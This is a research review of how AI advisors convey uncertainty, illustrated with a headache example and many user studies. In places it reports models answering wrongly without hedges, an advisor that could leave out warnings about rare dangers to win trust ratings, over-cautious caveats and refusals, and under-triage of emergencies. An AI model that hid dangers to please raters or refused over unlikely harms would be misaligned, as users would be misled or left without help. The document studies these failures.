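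Mei and colleagues then built a tool that picks out doubtful passages, ranks them by priority, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests what to do about it. In a small test with 18 people, it made checking more efficient and less taxing than ordinary confidence cues did. The approach has an obvious use in the headache example, where an advisor could suggest an easy check, such as asking whether the user's partner has headaches too, instead of saying "I'm not certain about this" and leaving the user to work out what to check.

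### Vague answers that people trust

An advisor can also deal with a doubtful claim by leaving it out. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested this on 148 employees of IBM, where they both work. Participants imagined that they were journalists and read four short AI-written biographies of people they had barely heard of. On average, 43% of the facts in the original biographies were false. Do and Geyer made five versions:

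| Version | Example | Trust in the AI (1–5) | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "moving to Paris in 1950" | 3.22 | 78% |
| False parts highlighted | The same words, with the false part in orange | 3.23 | 66% |
| True parts highlighted | The same words, with the true parts in blue | 3.31 | 78% |
| False parts removed | "[..]" | 3.87 | 86% |
| False parts made vague | "moving to another country in the 1950s" | 3.87 | 90% |

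People trusted the AI significantly more when it removed the false parts or made them vague, and they had good reason to, because those versions contained no false statements. People who saw those versions were also significantly better at judging statements about the person than people who saw the false parts highlighted. When the model can't reliably name the city someone moved to, "another country" isn't evasive, because the advisor couldn't have said more.

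But readers didn't seem to notice what was missing. They rated the vague version about as complete as the original (3.43 versus 3.45 out of 5). The version with visible gaps scored only a little lower, at 3.07, and the differences in completeness ratings between the five versions were not statistically significant. Do and Geyer suggest people might have rated the answers lower if they had known something important was missing.

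Users asking about a headache usually won't know that either. Suppose an advisor considers carbon monoxide, decides it is too unlikely to name, and writes that "factors in your home environment" can also cause headaches. That reply is evasive, but the user may find it complete. Do and Geyer hid only false claims, so their experiment doesn't show that people would trust an advisor that hid true and useful ones. It does show that an answer can lose specific details without seeming less complete, which makes trust ratings a poor target for preventing evasiveness. An advisor that aimed only for high ratings would have a reason to leave out any claim that might be wrong, including warnings about rare dangers, most of which turn out not to apply to the person reading them.

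### Whether stated doubt corrects false confidence

Access to an AI can make people less willing to admit they don't know something. Capraro, Marcoccia and Quattrociocchi (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people hard questions about films and let them answer "I don't know". Without AI, participants gave that answer 36% of the time in one study and 44% in another. When they could ask an AI, they almost never gave it. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that the 44% rate fell to 3%, while accuracy dropped from 27% to 9% and confidence rose from 30% to 76%.

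Capraro and colleagues chose questions that AI models tend to get wrong, such as the color of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and a model that usually got them wrong. This rules out the explanation that people were sensibly deferring to a reliable source, but it also makes the fall in accuracy far larger than most users would experience. Paying people to be accurate made little difference. According to The Next Web, it raised admissions of ignorance among people with AI from 3% to 8%, and Capraro and colleagues found no significant increase in a study of 812 people. The Next Web also describes work by researchers at Wharton, an American business school, in which people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time and were more confident than people working without AI. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender".

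Capraro and colleagues compared AI advice with no advice, so their results can't show whether a statement of doubt would have helped. Kim and colleagues' results suggest it would have helped somewhat. On questions the AI got wrong, participants were right 65% of the time without AI and 33% of the time when they saw its answers without any doubt. Participants who saw first-person doubt on half the answers were right on 48% of these questions, which made up slightly less than half of the drop. They were right 52% of the time when the AI's wrong answer included the doubt.

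Expressing doubt could work better when the doubt matches the AI's accuracy. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants first chose an answer, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on half of the puzzles. On eight puzzles, right advice was labelled high confidence and wrong advice low confidence. On seven, these labels were reversed, and on the other five the AI expressed medium confidence.

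The advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the confidence labels were a good guide, but by only 2 points when they were misleading. People who started with the right answer were more likely to give it up if wrong advice came with high confidence. People who started with a wrong answer usually kept it if right advice came with low confidence. All participants saw the same advice on the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain some of the gap. The labels were also more extreme than any real advisor's would be, since high-confidence advice was always right in one set and always wrong in the other.

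Participants' ratings were a poor guide to which labels helped them. On a four-point scale, they rated high-confidence advice much more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 versus 1.87), but advice with accurate labels only slightly more useful than advice with misleading ones (2.21 versus 2.09).

Stated doubt therefore seems able to correct some false confidence, but it helps most when the model expresses it about answers that are wrong. Steyvers and colleagues found that models' internal probabilities contain some information about which answers those are, but these probabilities are far from perfect. If a model is confidently wrong about the color of a uniform, stating its confidence will make people trust the wrong answer more.

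Users also need something else to rely on when they doubt the advice. Fregosi and colleagues' participants had already worked out their own answer, and Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web. Steyvers and colleagues' participants had only their own knowledge, and better wording didn't make their answers more accurate. Being able to look things up isn't always enough. Villavicencio and colleagues' participants could do so too, but they were no more accurate when they saw the AI's uncertainty. Users also have little to search for if the advisor expresses doubt without naming another possible answer.

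## Experiments on AI advisors that show several possible answers

A chatbot can produce a second possible answer by answering the question again, because language models choose their words partly at random and may reach a different conclusion. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) tested how people cope with seeing several attempts side by side. The researchers asked 252 people in Britain and the United States which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. ChatGPT sometimes answered the United Kingdom, which the researchers counted as correct, and sometimes Germany. Participants read one, two or three short passages, each giving one of these answers, and then answered three questions about what they had read, without being able to look anything up.

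Lee and colleagues' results all come from one question about Nobel prizes. People thought less of the AI's abilities when the passages disagreed. The paper also reports that disagreement improved comprehension, but the evidence for this is weaker. Average comprehension scores were similar whether or not the passages agreed, and a gain of about 0.13 standard deviations appeared only when the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as how many of the passages were correct. The gain held for people who read two passages but not for those who read three. When the researchers used their data to simulate models of different accuracy, two passages helped slightly at every level of accuracy and three did slight harm.

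The clearest effect was on whether people changed their minds. Among people whose first answer differed from the AI's, 19 of 21 switched when all three passages agreed, and 38 of 54 switched to the majority's answer when one passage disagreed. So a disagreeing passage made people less likely to switch, but it didn't help them tell which answer was right. They switched to the majority's answer 71% of the time when it was right and 69% of the time when it was wrong.

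Some of Lee and colleagues' participants simply counted the passages as votes, which is easier with more passages. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people at their university, nearly all postgraduates, one answer from GPT-4, ten answers, or ten answers with their similarities highlighted in color. The number of answers had no significant overall effect on questionnaire responses about workload, trust and how human the system seemed. With only 19 people, the study could have missed a small or moderate effect.

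In interviews, one participant said that on seeing many different answers, "I think, okay, it has no idea what it's talking about". Another thought varied answers showed how much the system knew. A third said that if the main answer never changed, "I wouldn't even check Google".

One of the study's questions shows why that would be a mistake. It was a riddle about which of three girls has an elder brother. Keira is the oldest child in her family and has a brother, while Clarissa is the youngest in hers and also has a brother. The answer must be Clarissa, but eight of the ten responses on the screen began by naming Keira. Repeating a question exposes errors that a model makes occasionally, but not an error it makes nearly every time. Ten matching answers will make that error look better supported.

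### Contradictions and agreement

A single answer can also contradict itself. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that adding an explanation generally made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when it had no explanation. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and the researchers used contradictions that the models had happened to produce, so something else about those three questions may have made people rely less on the answers.

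Still, it makes sense that contradictions would help lay users, who can notice them without knowing the subject. If an advisor writes that the headaches start before the user gets home and, two sentences later, that something in the house causes them, anyone can see that the account needs checking.

Showing people that an AI's sources agree can mislead them. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with help from an AI that combined photographs with written specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the separate assessment from each source. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two sources agreed. Agreement was therefore no sign of accuracy, but seeing it made people follow the advice more. Seeing disagreement made no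 difference to their decisions.

Explanations improved accuracy in this experiment, but the researchers found that they, too, worked by making people follow the advice more. With an AI that is right three times out of four, following the advice more raises accuracy even if people are no better at spotting its errors.

Outside the experiment, it would often be reasonable to trust sources that agree, since two independent sources rarely make the same mistake. But users can't easily tell whether the sources are independent. An advisor might say that the time of day and the user's tired eyes both point to eye strain, when both facts reflect the same eight hours at a screen. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for the reliability of the advice.

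Oddly, disagreement had no effect here, although it had made Lee and colleagues' participants more independent. Perhaps the combined price made the conflict look resolved, whereas readers of the passages about Nobel laureates had to resolve it themselves. If so, a ranked list may alarm people less than two contradictory answers, but may also prompt less thought.

### Sets that grow with the model's doubt

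Conformal prediction is a statistical method that varies how many answers an AI advisor shows for each question. It turns the model's probabilities into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. This expresses doubt more precisely than always showing three answers, because some questions warrant one answer and others six.

Suppose a developer has 99 past headache cases in which doctors established the cause. The developer scores each case by subtracting from 1 the probability that the model gave to the true cause, so a high score means the model gave it a low probability. The developer puts the scores in order from lowest to highest and finds the 90th, which is, say, 0.91. For each new user, the set includes every cause with a score below 0.91, which means every cause the model gives a probability above 9%.

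The table applies this cut-off to the earlier illustrative probabilities for two users. One mentions only their own headaches, and the other adds that everyone else at home gets them on the same evenings.

| Cause | Own headaches only | Everyone at home has them |
|---|---|---|
| Eye strain | 50%, included | 42%, included |
| Tension | 39.8%, included | 33%, included |
| Dehydration | 10%, included | 8%, left out |
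| Carbon monoxide | 0.2%, left out | 17%, included |

The 90% guarantee holds if new users resemble the past cases, even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate, because a poor model will meet the target by producing larger sets. But the guarantee is an average over everyone, so the sets can miss the right answer much more often for a particular group.

People with a leaking boiler could be such a group. If carbon monoxide causes 1 in 500 of the headaches, an advisor could leave it out of every set and easily meet a 90% target. A cut-off low enough to include an answer with a probability of 0.2% would also fill the sets with other unlikely causes. Conformal prediction treats all missed answers as equally bad, so an advisor could use it to choose how many likely causes to list but would need a separate rule for dangerous ones.

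Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether people make better choices with conformal sets than with lists of fixed length. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, named the emotion in Reddit comments, or classified names in sentences from Wikipedia. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. For the comment "You're right, it's relatable. Hope everything's OK for you", the set was admiration, approval and optimism, with a note that the answer was one of these with 92% probability.

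The researchers set up the two kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often, but people were more accurate with conformal sets on all three tasks. On the Reddit comments, for example, they got 59% right, compared with 55% for people who saw three answers every time.

Much of the advantage seems to come from the sets with only one answer. The sets averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers and helped most when the model was confident enough to give just one. When Cresswell and colleagues used a version of the method that produced slightly larger sets for the comments, accuracy fell to 57%. So the experiment supports dropping unnecessary alternatives at least as much as offering alternatives. The model's first choice was right 67% of the time on the comments, more often than the people it was helping.

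*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports less favorable results from a larger experiment. The researchers asked 600 people to label photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. One group had no AI. Each of the other groups saw either the model's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with their probabilities, or a conformal set without probabilities. The researchers had added heavy blur, snow or frost to most photographs, which made them unlike those the model had learned from. The table gives the percentage of labels that people got right for some image types.

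| Photographs | Average size of set | One answer | Ten answers | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, distorted | 5 or 28 | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Hard, undistorted, smaller sets | 8 | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Hard, distorted, smaller sets | 30 | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Hard, distorted, larger sets | 91 | 41% | 30% | 51% |

Sets also tended to do worse than the other AI displays on easy, undistorted photographs, where the model's first answer was nearly always right and extra answers gave people more chances to pick a wrong one. The usefulness of sets therefore depended more on a photograph's difficulty than on its familiarity. On hard, distorted photographs, the top answer was usually wrong and the top ten often missed the right label, but the sets still contained it nine times out of ten.

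Even so, a set of 91 labels isn't necessarily good advice. On the hard, distorted photographs with the largest sets, people with no AI got 52% right, about the same as people who saw sets and more than those who saw one answer or ten. On the hard, distorted photographs with smaller sets, people with no AI got only 24% right, so the sets did help there. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an advisor might do better to withhold its predictions when the set would be very large.

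The results of the two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Cresswell and colleagues' questions had 10 or 20 possible answers, so their sets were short. Their fixed lists also didn't show which answer was most likely, whereas Zhang and colleagues' lists included probabilities. A conformal set without probabilities shows doubt only through its size, and readers may find "eye strain, 90%" more useful than a set of five causes. Cresswell and colleagues also told participants the correct answer after every question, so participants could learn how far to trust the sets. Chatbot users seldom get that chance.

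People also miss right answers in long lists. When Zhang and colleagues' participants mislabelled an undistorted photograph, the right label was among the AI's suggestions in 60% of the errors by people with conformal sets and 80% of the errors by people with ten answers. People also didn't seem to notice which display helped them. Over the whole task, accuracy was 66% with sets, 64% with ten answers, 63% with one and 41% with no AI, but people offered slightly less to use the sets again than to use the list of ten.

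### Evidence without a recommendation

A list of possible answers gives no reason for choosing among them. *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes that an advisor should supply the reasons and leave out the recommendation. Miller imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always says what to do and then defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

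Miller calls his proposal evaluative AI. His example is a tool for diagnosing a skin lesion, which could have any of seven causes. The tool highlights the three most likely, and the doctor chooses which to examine. If the doctor picks basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool shows that the lesion's position, color, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of color count against it. The doctor can then examine melanoma in the same way, and the tool never selects a single diagnosis.

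He argues that recommendations encourage people to fixate on one answer. Even an explanation usually supports the machine's choice, so someone who suspects a different answer gets no help in testing it. He concedes that his approach takes more effort and that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too. He recommends the approach for infrequent, fairly important decisions by people who have time to explore.

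The evening headache fits that description, but the method can miss a rare danger. If the tool first filters out unlikely causes, it will discard carbon monoxide. If it waits for the user to propose a cause, someone who has never thought about the boiler won't ask for the evidence.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a working system in *Towards the New XAI* and tested it on 302 lay people. Participants judged whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. They saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location, and spread 100 points across the three prices according to how likely each was. The system measured how strongly each fact supported each price by taking the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In base 10, a yes to the earlier question about the rest of the household would score 2 in favor of carbon monoxide, because its likelihood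 ratio was 100.

One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it. A second saw only that evidence. The third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, with no recommendation. The third group made the best judgements and took no longer than the others. Its average Brier score was 0.27, compared with 0.29 and 0.30 for the other groups (lower is better).

The third group was also much less likely to repeat the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong, they agreed with it 53% of the time, compared with 74% in the group that saw recommendations. But they also disagreed with it more often when it was right (24% versus 18%). People who saw only the evidence for a hidden recommendation disagreed with correct predictions 41% of the time, probably because they couldn't compare that evidence with anything.

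In a second experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 people to explain their choices. Those who saw the evidence for every price referred to it more often than the other groups did, and some noticed when two prices had equally good support. But evidence can mislead people, just as a recommendation can. For one house whose true price was high, all the evidence supported a medium price, and everyone who saw that evidence chose medium.

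*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit from a similar system. Kornowicz asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. The participants saw 20 facts about each stranger, including age, education and whether the person smoked. He assigned the participants to five groups.

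| Help from the AI | Brier score | Seconds per person judged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Its estimated probability | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Probability and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative group's average score was only slightly better than the 0.25 a person would get by always answering 50%. The differences in score between the groups could be due to chance, but there is no sign of an improvement. The differences in time are less likely to be due to chance, and all three groups that had evidence took longer than those with no AI.

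Kornowicz attributes the result partly to superficial use of the evidence. That may be right, but 63% of the evaluative group opened the evidence on both sides for every person they judged. Most opened the two sides within seconds of each other, which suggests they did it more out of routine than to look for information. When describing how they had decided, people in this group mentioned about half as many facts about the strangers as people without AI did (1.6 versus 3.1). The evidence may therefore have replaced some of their own thinking.

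### Why the two tests disagree

The choice of task may matter most. Le and colleagues' participants compared three prices, so seeing the evidence for each gave them information that evidence for a single recommendation could not. Kornowicz's participants answered a yes-or-no question, and because any fact that supports an income above the median counts equally against one below it, they had only one hypothesis to examine. Miller's lesion has seven possible causes, which makes it much more like the house prices. Kornowicz's participants also had 20 facts to weigh instead of 6, and had to click to see the evidence, which Le and colleagues displayed automatically.

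The models' accuracy could also explain part of the conflict between the results. Le and colleagues chose houses so that their model was wrong on half of them, which rewards people for resisting it. Their evidence display reduced how often people followed the model's wrong predictions by about 21 percentage points, but increased how often they rejected its right ones by about 7 points. If those rates stayed the same, the gain and the loss would cancel out for a model that is right about 76% of the time. Kornowicz's model was right for 15 of the 20 people in his sample, or 75%, so by this rough calculation we would expect no benefit in his experiment. The calculation also suggests that withholding recommendations could do harm when the advisor is much more accurate than that.

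Chance may also explain why Le and colleagues found a benefit and Kornowicz didn't. Kornowicz's participants each made only four judgements, compared with 12 in Le and colleagues' experiment, and their scores varied about twice as much. Kornowicz probably wouldn't have detected an improvement of the size that Le and colleagues found, about 0.02 on the Brier score. But his evaluative group had the worst average score of the five groups, so a larger sample wouldn't necessarily have shown a benefit.

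Kornowicz's experiment has the clear advantage of including a group without AI. Le and colleagues had no such group, so their results show that evidence on every price worked better than the alternatives, but not that it worked better than no help. Neither experiment tested a ranked list with evidence for each item, which is closest to what a chatbot would write about a headache.

### Clinicians who use a model's differential diagnosis

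Doctors can evaluate a list of possible diagnoses better than most people can. In a Google study, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025), Daniel McDuff and colleagues had 20 clinicians work on 302 difficult cases from published case reports. Each clinician first listed possible diagnoses without help. They then revised the list using either search engines and standard medical resources, or those resources plus a language model that could generate its own list.

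Clinicians included the right diagnosis in their top ten 52% of the time with the model, 44% with search alone and 36% with no assistance. The model's own lists included it 59% of the time, so clinicians did better with the model's help but would have scored higher still by copying its list.

This scoring method favours long lists. Clinicians get credit for including the right disease anywhere in their top ten, even if they added the model's suggestions without deciding whether they were plausible. Patients also need their doctor to choose which test to do first. Published case reports are also usually puzzles, in which an unusual diagnosis is much more likely to be right than in a GP's surgery.

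A 2024 randomized trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues used a more demanding measure. It gave doctors credit for the right answer, their reasoning for and against each diagnosis, and their next steps. Among 50 physicians, those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Its answers evidently contained useful material that the physicians didn't ask for or didn't accept. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither compared a list of suggestions with a single one.

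In a 2020 study of skin lesions, Philipp Tschandl and colleagues showed clinicians a model's probabilities for the same seven causes as in Miller's example. The clinicians' accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, and the least experienced improved most. Experts may need such a list less, but when the researchers made the AI give faulty advice, it misled experts as well as beginners.

Experts can also rely too little on an AI's advice. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who formed their own opinion first were less likely to use an AI's advice, even when the AI was more accurate. A doctor who has already settled on tension headache may skim the other diagnoses an AI lists.

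Miller describes a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best decisions came from those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept every option open did not do much better. This is an argument for AI advisors to list several explanations, name a clear favorite, and say what would prove it wrong. For example, a reply could say that eye strain is the most likely cause of a user's headaches, but that headaches on days without a screen would rule it out.

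### Who can test a list

Some benefits of seeing several answers don't require expertise. Anyone can notice that two passages name different countries, and noticing this makes people less willing to accept either on trust. When a set contains only one answer, the reader also doesn't have to choose. But to find the right answer in a longer list, users need some way to test the items. Zhang and colleagues' participants could at least look at the photograph again, while the lay people who took medical scenarios to chatbots in Bean and colleagues' study had no similar way to check.

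None of these experiments gave the same list to both lay people and professionals. Tschandl and colleagues compared more and less experienced clinicians, but even their beginners had medical training. The lay studies used cars, houses and photographs, while the studies of doctors used difficult cases, so comparing their results can't separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty. A direct test would give patients and GPs the same cases, with either one suggestion or a ranked list, and count how often each group took the right next step.

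Such a test should also vary what people can find out. A GP knows more about headaches, but the user can ask their partner, look at the boiler and fit an alarm.

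## What developers ask for and what current models do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should behave, and both want the models to admit doubt without adding too many caveats. OpenAI's rules are in the Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behavior. Anthropic's are in a constitution for its Claude models, the latest version of which came out in January 2026.

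### The written rules

In earlier versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI told its assistant to express doubt whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. It also ranked answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) listed expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes, along with giving users the information they need to make their own decisions.

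The ranking gives the order of the answers but not the distances between them, which determine when to hedge. Suppose that, compared with stating an answer confidently, hedging lowers the score by 1 point when the answer is right and raises it by 9 points when the answer is wrong. An advisor whose chance of being wrong is q should then hedge when 9q is greater than 1 − q, or when q is above 10%. If hedging a wrong answer raises the score by only 1 point, the threshold is 50%. The ranking also doesn't account for omissions. "Eye strain" would count as confident and right for many people with evening headaches, even if the reply didn't mention the boiler.

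OpenAI treated these rules as defaults. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" and the rule about stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions as guidelines, the level that other instructions can override most easily. A user who asks for a one-line answer can therefore waive the caveats, including a warning about a danger they have never heard of.

OpenAI has since revised the Spec several times. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the company's notes, describes a larger revision on October 29. OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values, including honesty, harm minimization and human agency, and left more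 to the model's judgment by dropping most of the detailed style guidance.

Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence, to share relevant information by default, and to avoid deliberate vagueness. It also lists familiar failures of over-caution, such as adding needless caveats and refusing reasonable requests by citing unlikely harms.

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) turns similar aims into a scoring system. Replies to 5,000 health conversations gain or lose points under criteria written by doctors. The criteria for handling uncertainty depend on its source. If the user could resolve the uncertainty, a good reply asks for the missing facts. If nobody could, it acknowledges the uncertainty, and if there is hardly any, it answers plainly. Other criteria cover emergencies, including cases that are urgent only if some further fact is true. The headache, for example, is urgent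 if the user's partner has one too.

These rules agree on the aim but leave several choices to the model. Neither company says how likely or how severe a harm must be to warrant a caveat. By the earlier calculation, a 1 in 500 chance of carbon monoxide easily justifies a sentence about an alarm, but a model could also dismiss it as an unlikely harm. Anthropic's warning about unlikely harms concerns refusals, so it neither requires nor forbids mentioning the boiler.

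HealthBench rewards completeness as well as asking for context, so a reply that asks one good question and stops may score lower than one that covers every possibility and then asks.

OpenAI's 2025 guidance also told the assistant to avoid percentages unless someone asked for them. Avoiding them sounds natural in conversation, but evidence shows that readers take "unlikely" to mean anything from a remote chance to one in three. The October revision may have removed this default along with the other style guidance.

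### Guesses that look like answers

Models often guess without any sign that they are guessing. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five models 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one that left out the person or thing the question was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

| What the models did | Complete question | Key detail missing |
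|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Answered wrongly | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked for the detail or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |

Some of the shortened questions still contained enough clues to identify the answer, so the models didn't always need to ask for clarification. But they answered two-thirds of the shortened questions, and 52% of those answers were wrong. Only 27 of the 471 answers (5.7%) stated an assumption or mentioned that information was missing. "If you mean Geronimo, he was Apache" takes hardly any longer to read than "Apache", and it lets a user who meant someone else correct the mistake.

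Wrong answers usually came without any warning, as 75.3% of them contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, so a user could reasonably take "I think" as a reason to check. But unhedged answers were still wrong 40.2% of the time, so the absence of a hedge was little reassurance.

Sadi and colleagues used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well the wording separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer expresses more doubt than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

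The models scored 0.56. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If you paired a right answer with a wrong one, only the wrong one would have a hedge about 22% of the time, and only the right one 8% of the time. In the other 70% of pairs, both or neither would have a hedge, and you would have to guess. Betting on the unhedged answer would therefore win about 57% of the time, close to the reported figure, which also takes account of especially assertive words such as "definitely". The internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues studied separated right answers from wrong ones 75% to 78% of the time, although those were different models and questions.

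The 75.3% figure probably overstates how certain the answers sounded. Sadi and colleagues counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but put "likely" and "generally" in a middle category with plain statements. They also used the lowest available reasoning settings and told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged caveats. Fourteen of the questions referred to multiple-choice options that the models weren't given. None of this explains why the models hedged wrong answers to incomplete questions about as often as wrong answers to complete ones (27.3% versus 22.3%, a difference that could be due to chance).

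Asking a model for its confidence doesn't necessarily help. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers asked chatbots to judge how urgently people needed psychiatric care and to rate their confidence. The chatbots rated their confidence "high" 95.6% of the time, including in all 23 cases where they underestimated the urgency of an emergency, so the ratings couldn't be used to spot those errors.

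### Choosing a word for a probability

A model that has a good estimate still has to put it into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated forecasts of events such as floods, cancer and severe allergic reactions. Each forecast was a list of 100 probabilities, such as 8%, 6% and 12%, scattered around a central value. The models had to choose one of seven terms for the event's likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was.

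The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on whether its stronger terms went with higher numbers, and deducted for terms it never used. They call this calibration, but it doesn't require stated confidence to match results. A model could exaggerate every probability and still put the terms in the right order.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood, and the next best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78. GPT-5.4's terms also came close to published definitions, with an average error of 8 percentage points. Most of the other models had average errors between 24 and 41 points, and all nine tended to overstate how likely events were.

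On certainty, no model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. To check whether the trouble was in working out the spread of 100 numbers, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues repeated the test and gave the models the central value and a measure of how tightly the forecasts clustered around it. No model improved on either task. The researchers conclude that the difficulty is in putting a known quantity into words, which means connecting a chatbot to a good statistical model wouldn't be enough to make it explain risks well.

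The certainty scores may understate how well the models did. Even the least certain forecasts mostly stayed within about 14 percentage points of the central value, so it was reasonable never to describe one as "completely uncertain", but models lost marks for leaving the term out. When the researchers measured certainty by the spread of the forecast instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. The test also included no central value below 5%, which is 25 times the illustrative 1 in 500 chance of carbon monoxide. A model that describes 5% and 15% correctly might still choose the wrong words for a rare danger.

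### Longer lists for more anxious questions

When people describe symptoms in their own words, models tend to offer more possible diagnoses than doctors do. *Green Shielding* (Li, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 2,697 questions that patients sent to an online medical service. The doctors who originally replied usually named a few leading possibilities. Li and colleagues interpret the models' longer lists as a way to hedge and to appear comprehensive.

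The researchers judged the lists against reference answers that three other models wrote for each question. A diagnosis counted as plausible, highly likely or dangerous enough to need considering if at least two of those three models put it in that category. Most diagnoses on the tested models' lists were plausible, but the lists often omitted highly likely and dangerous conditions. Longer lists tended to include more of both.

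The length of a list also depended on how the patient asked. Li and colleagues rewrote each question as a short, third-person clinical description, followed by a single request for a diagnosis. They kept the medical facts but removed expressions of fear, irrelevant details, the patient's own guesses and extra requests such as "what should I take for it?" Given the rewritten questions, the models produced shorter lists with a higher share of plausible diagnoses but fewer of the likely and dangerous conditions. The models also admitted uncertainty less often and made more claims about the patient that the question didn't support.

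Removing guesses and irrelevant details had little effect on its own. Changing the tone or the format of the question had more effect, and changing both had even more. In a preliminary test on exam questions, adding a sentence that conveyed urgency and anxiety barely changed GPT-4.1-mini's overall accuracy, which fell from 59.9% to 58.7% on one set. But 13.6% of its answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Telling the model about a mistaken belief lowered its accuracy on the same set to 49.2%.

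This is worrying for anyone who describes a serious problem calmly. Two people with the same leaking boiler could get different lists, and the one who writes in a clinical tone may be less likely to see carbon monoxide mentioned. It also makes the obvious advice to users, to state the facts and leave out the emotion, less useful, because following it might get them a tidier answer that omits the danger.

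The evidence on dangerous conditions is limited because models also wrote the reference answers, so this method will miss any condition that all the models tend to omit. Two clinicians checked 50 of the questions and agreed that in 10 of them the dangerous group lacked at least one condition. Li and colleagues don't claim that either way of asking is better, since the right balance between a short list and a complete one depends on the user and the stakes.

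### Emergencies and home care

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to give the public guidance on health, including how soon to see a doctor. The researchers wrote 60 short cases and tested each in 16 versions, for a total of 960 responses. The versions varied details such as the patient's race or whether a relative played down the symptoms. Each time, ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department.

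In the clear emergencies, it chose a less urgent option in 33 of 64 responses (52%). In the cases that needed only home care, it chose a more urgent one in 83 of 128 (64.8%), usually by suggesting a routine appointment. It never sent a home-care case to an emergency department.

These figures suggest that ChatGPT Health avoids both extremes, but the 52% covers only two conditions. The 64 emergency responses came from four cases, covering a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. When the researchers added stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health recognized the emergency in all 128 responses. It seems to handle textbook emergencies better than conditions that become dangerous as they progress.

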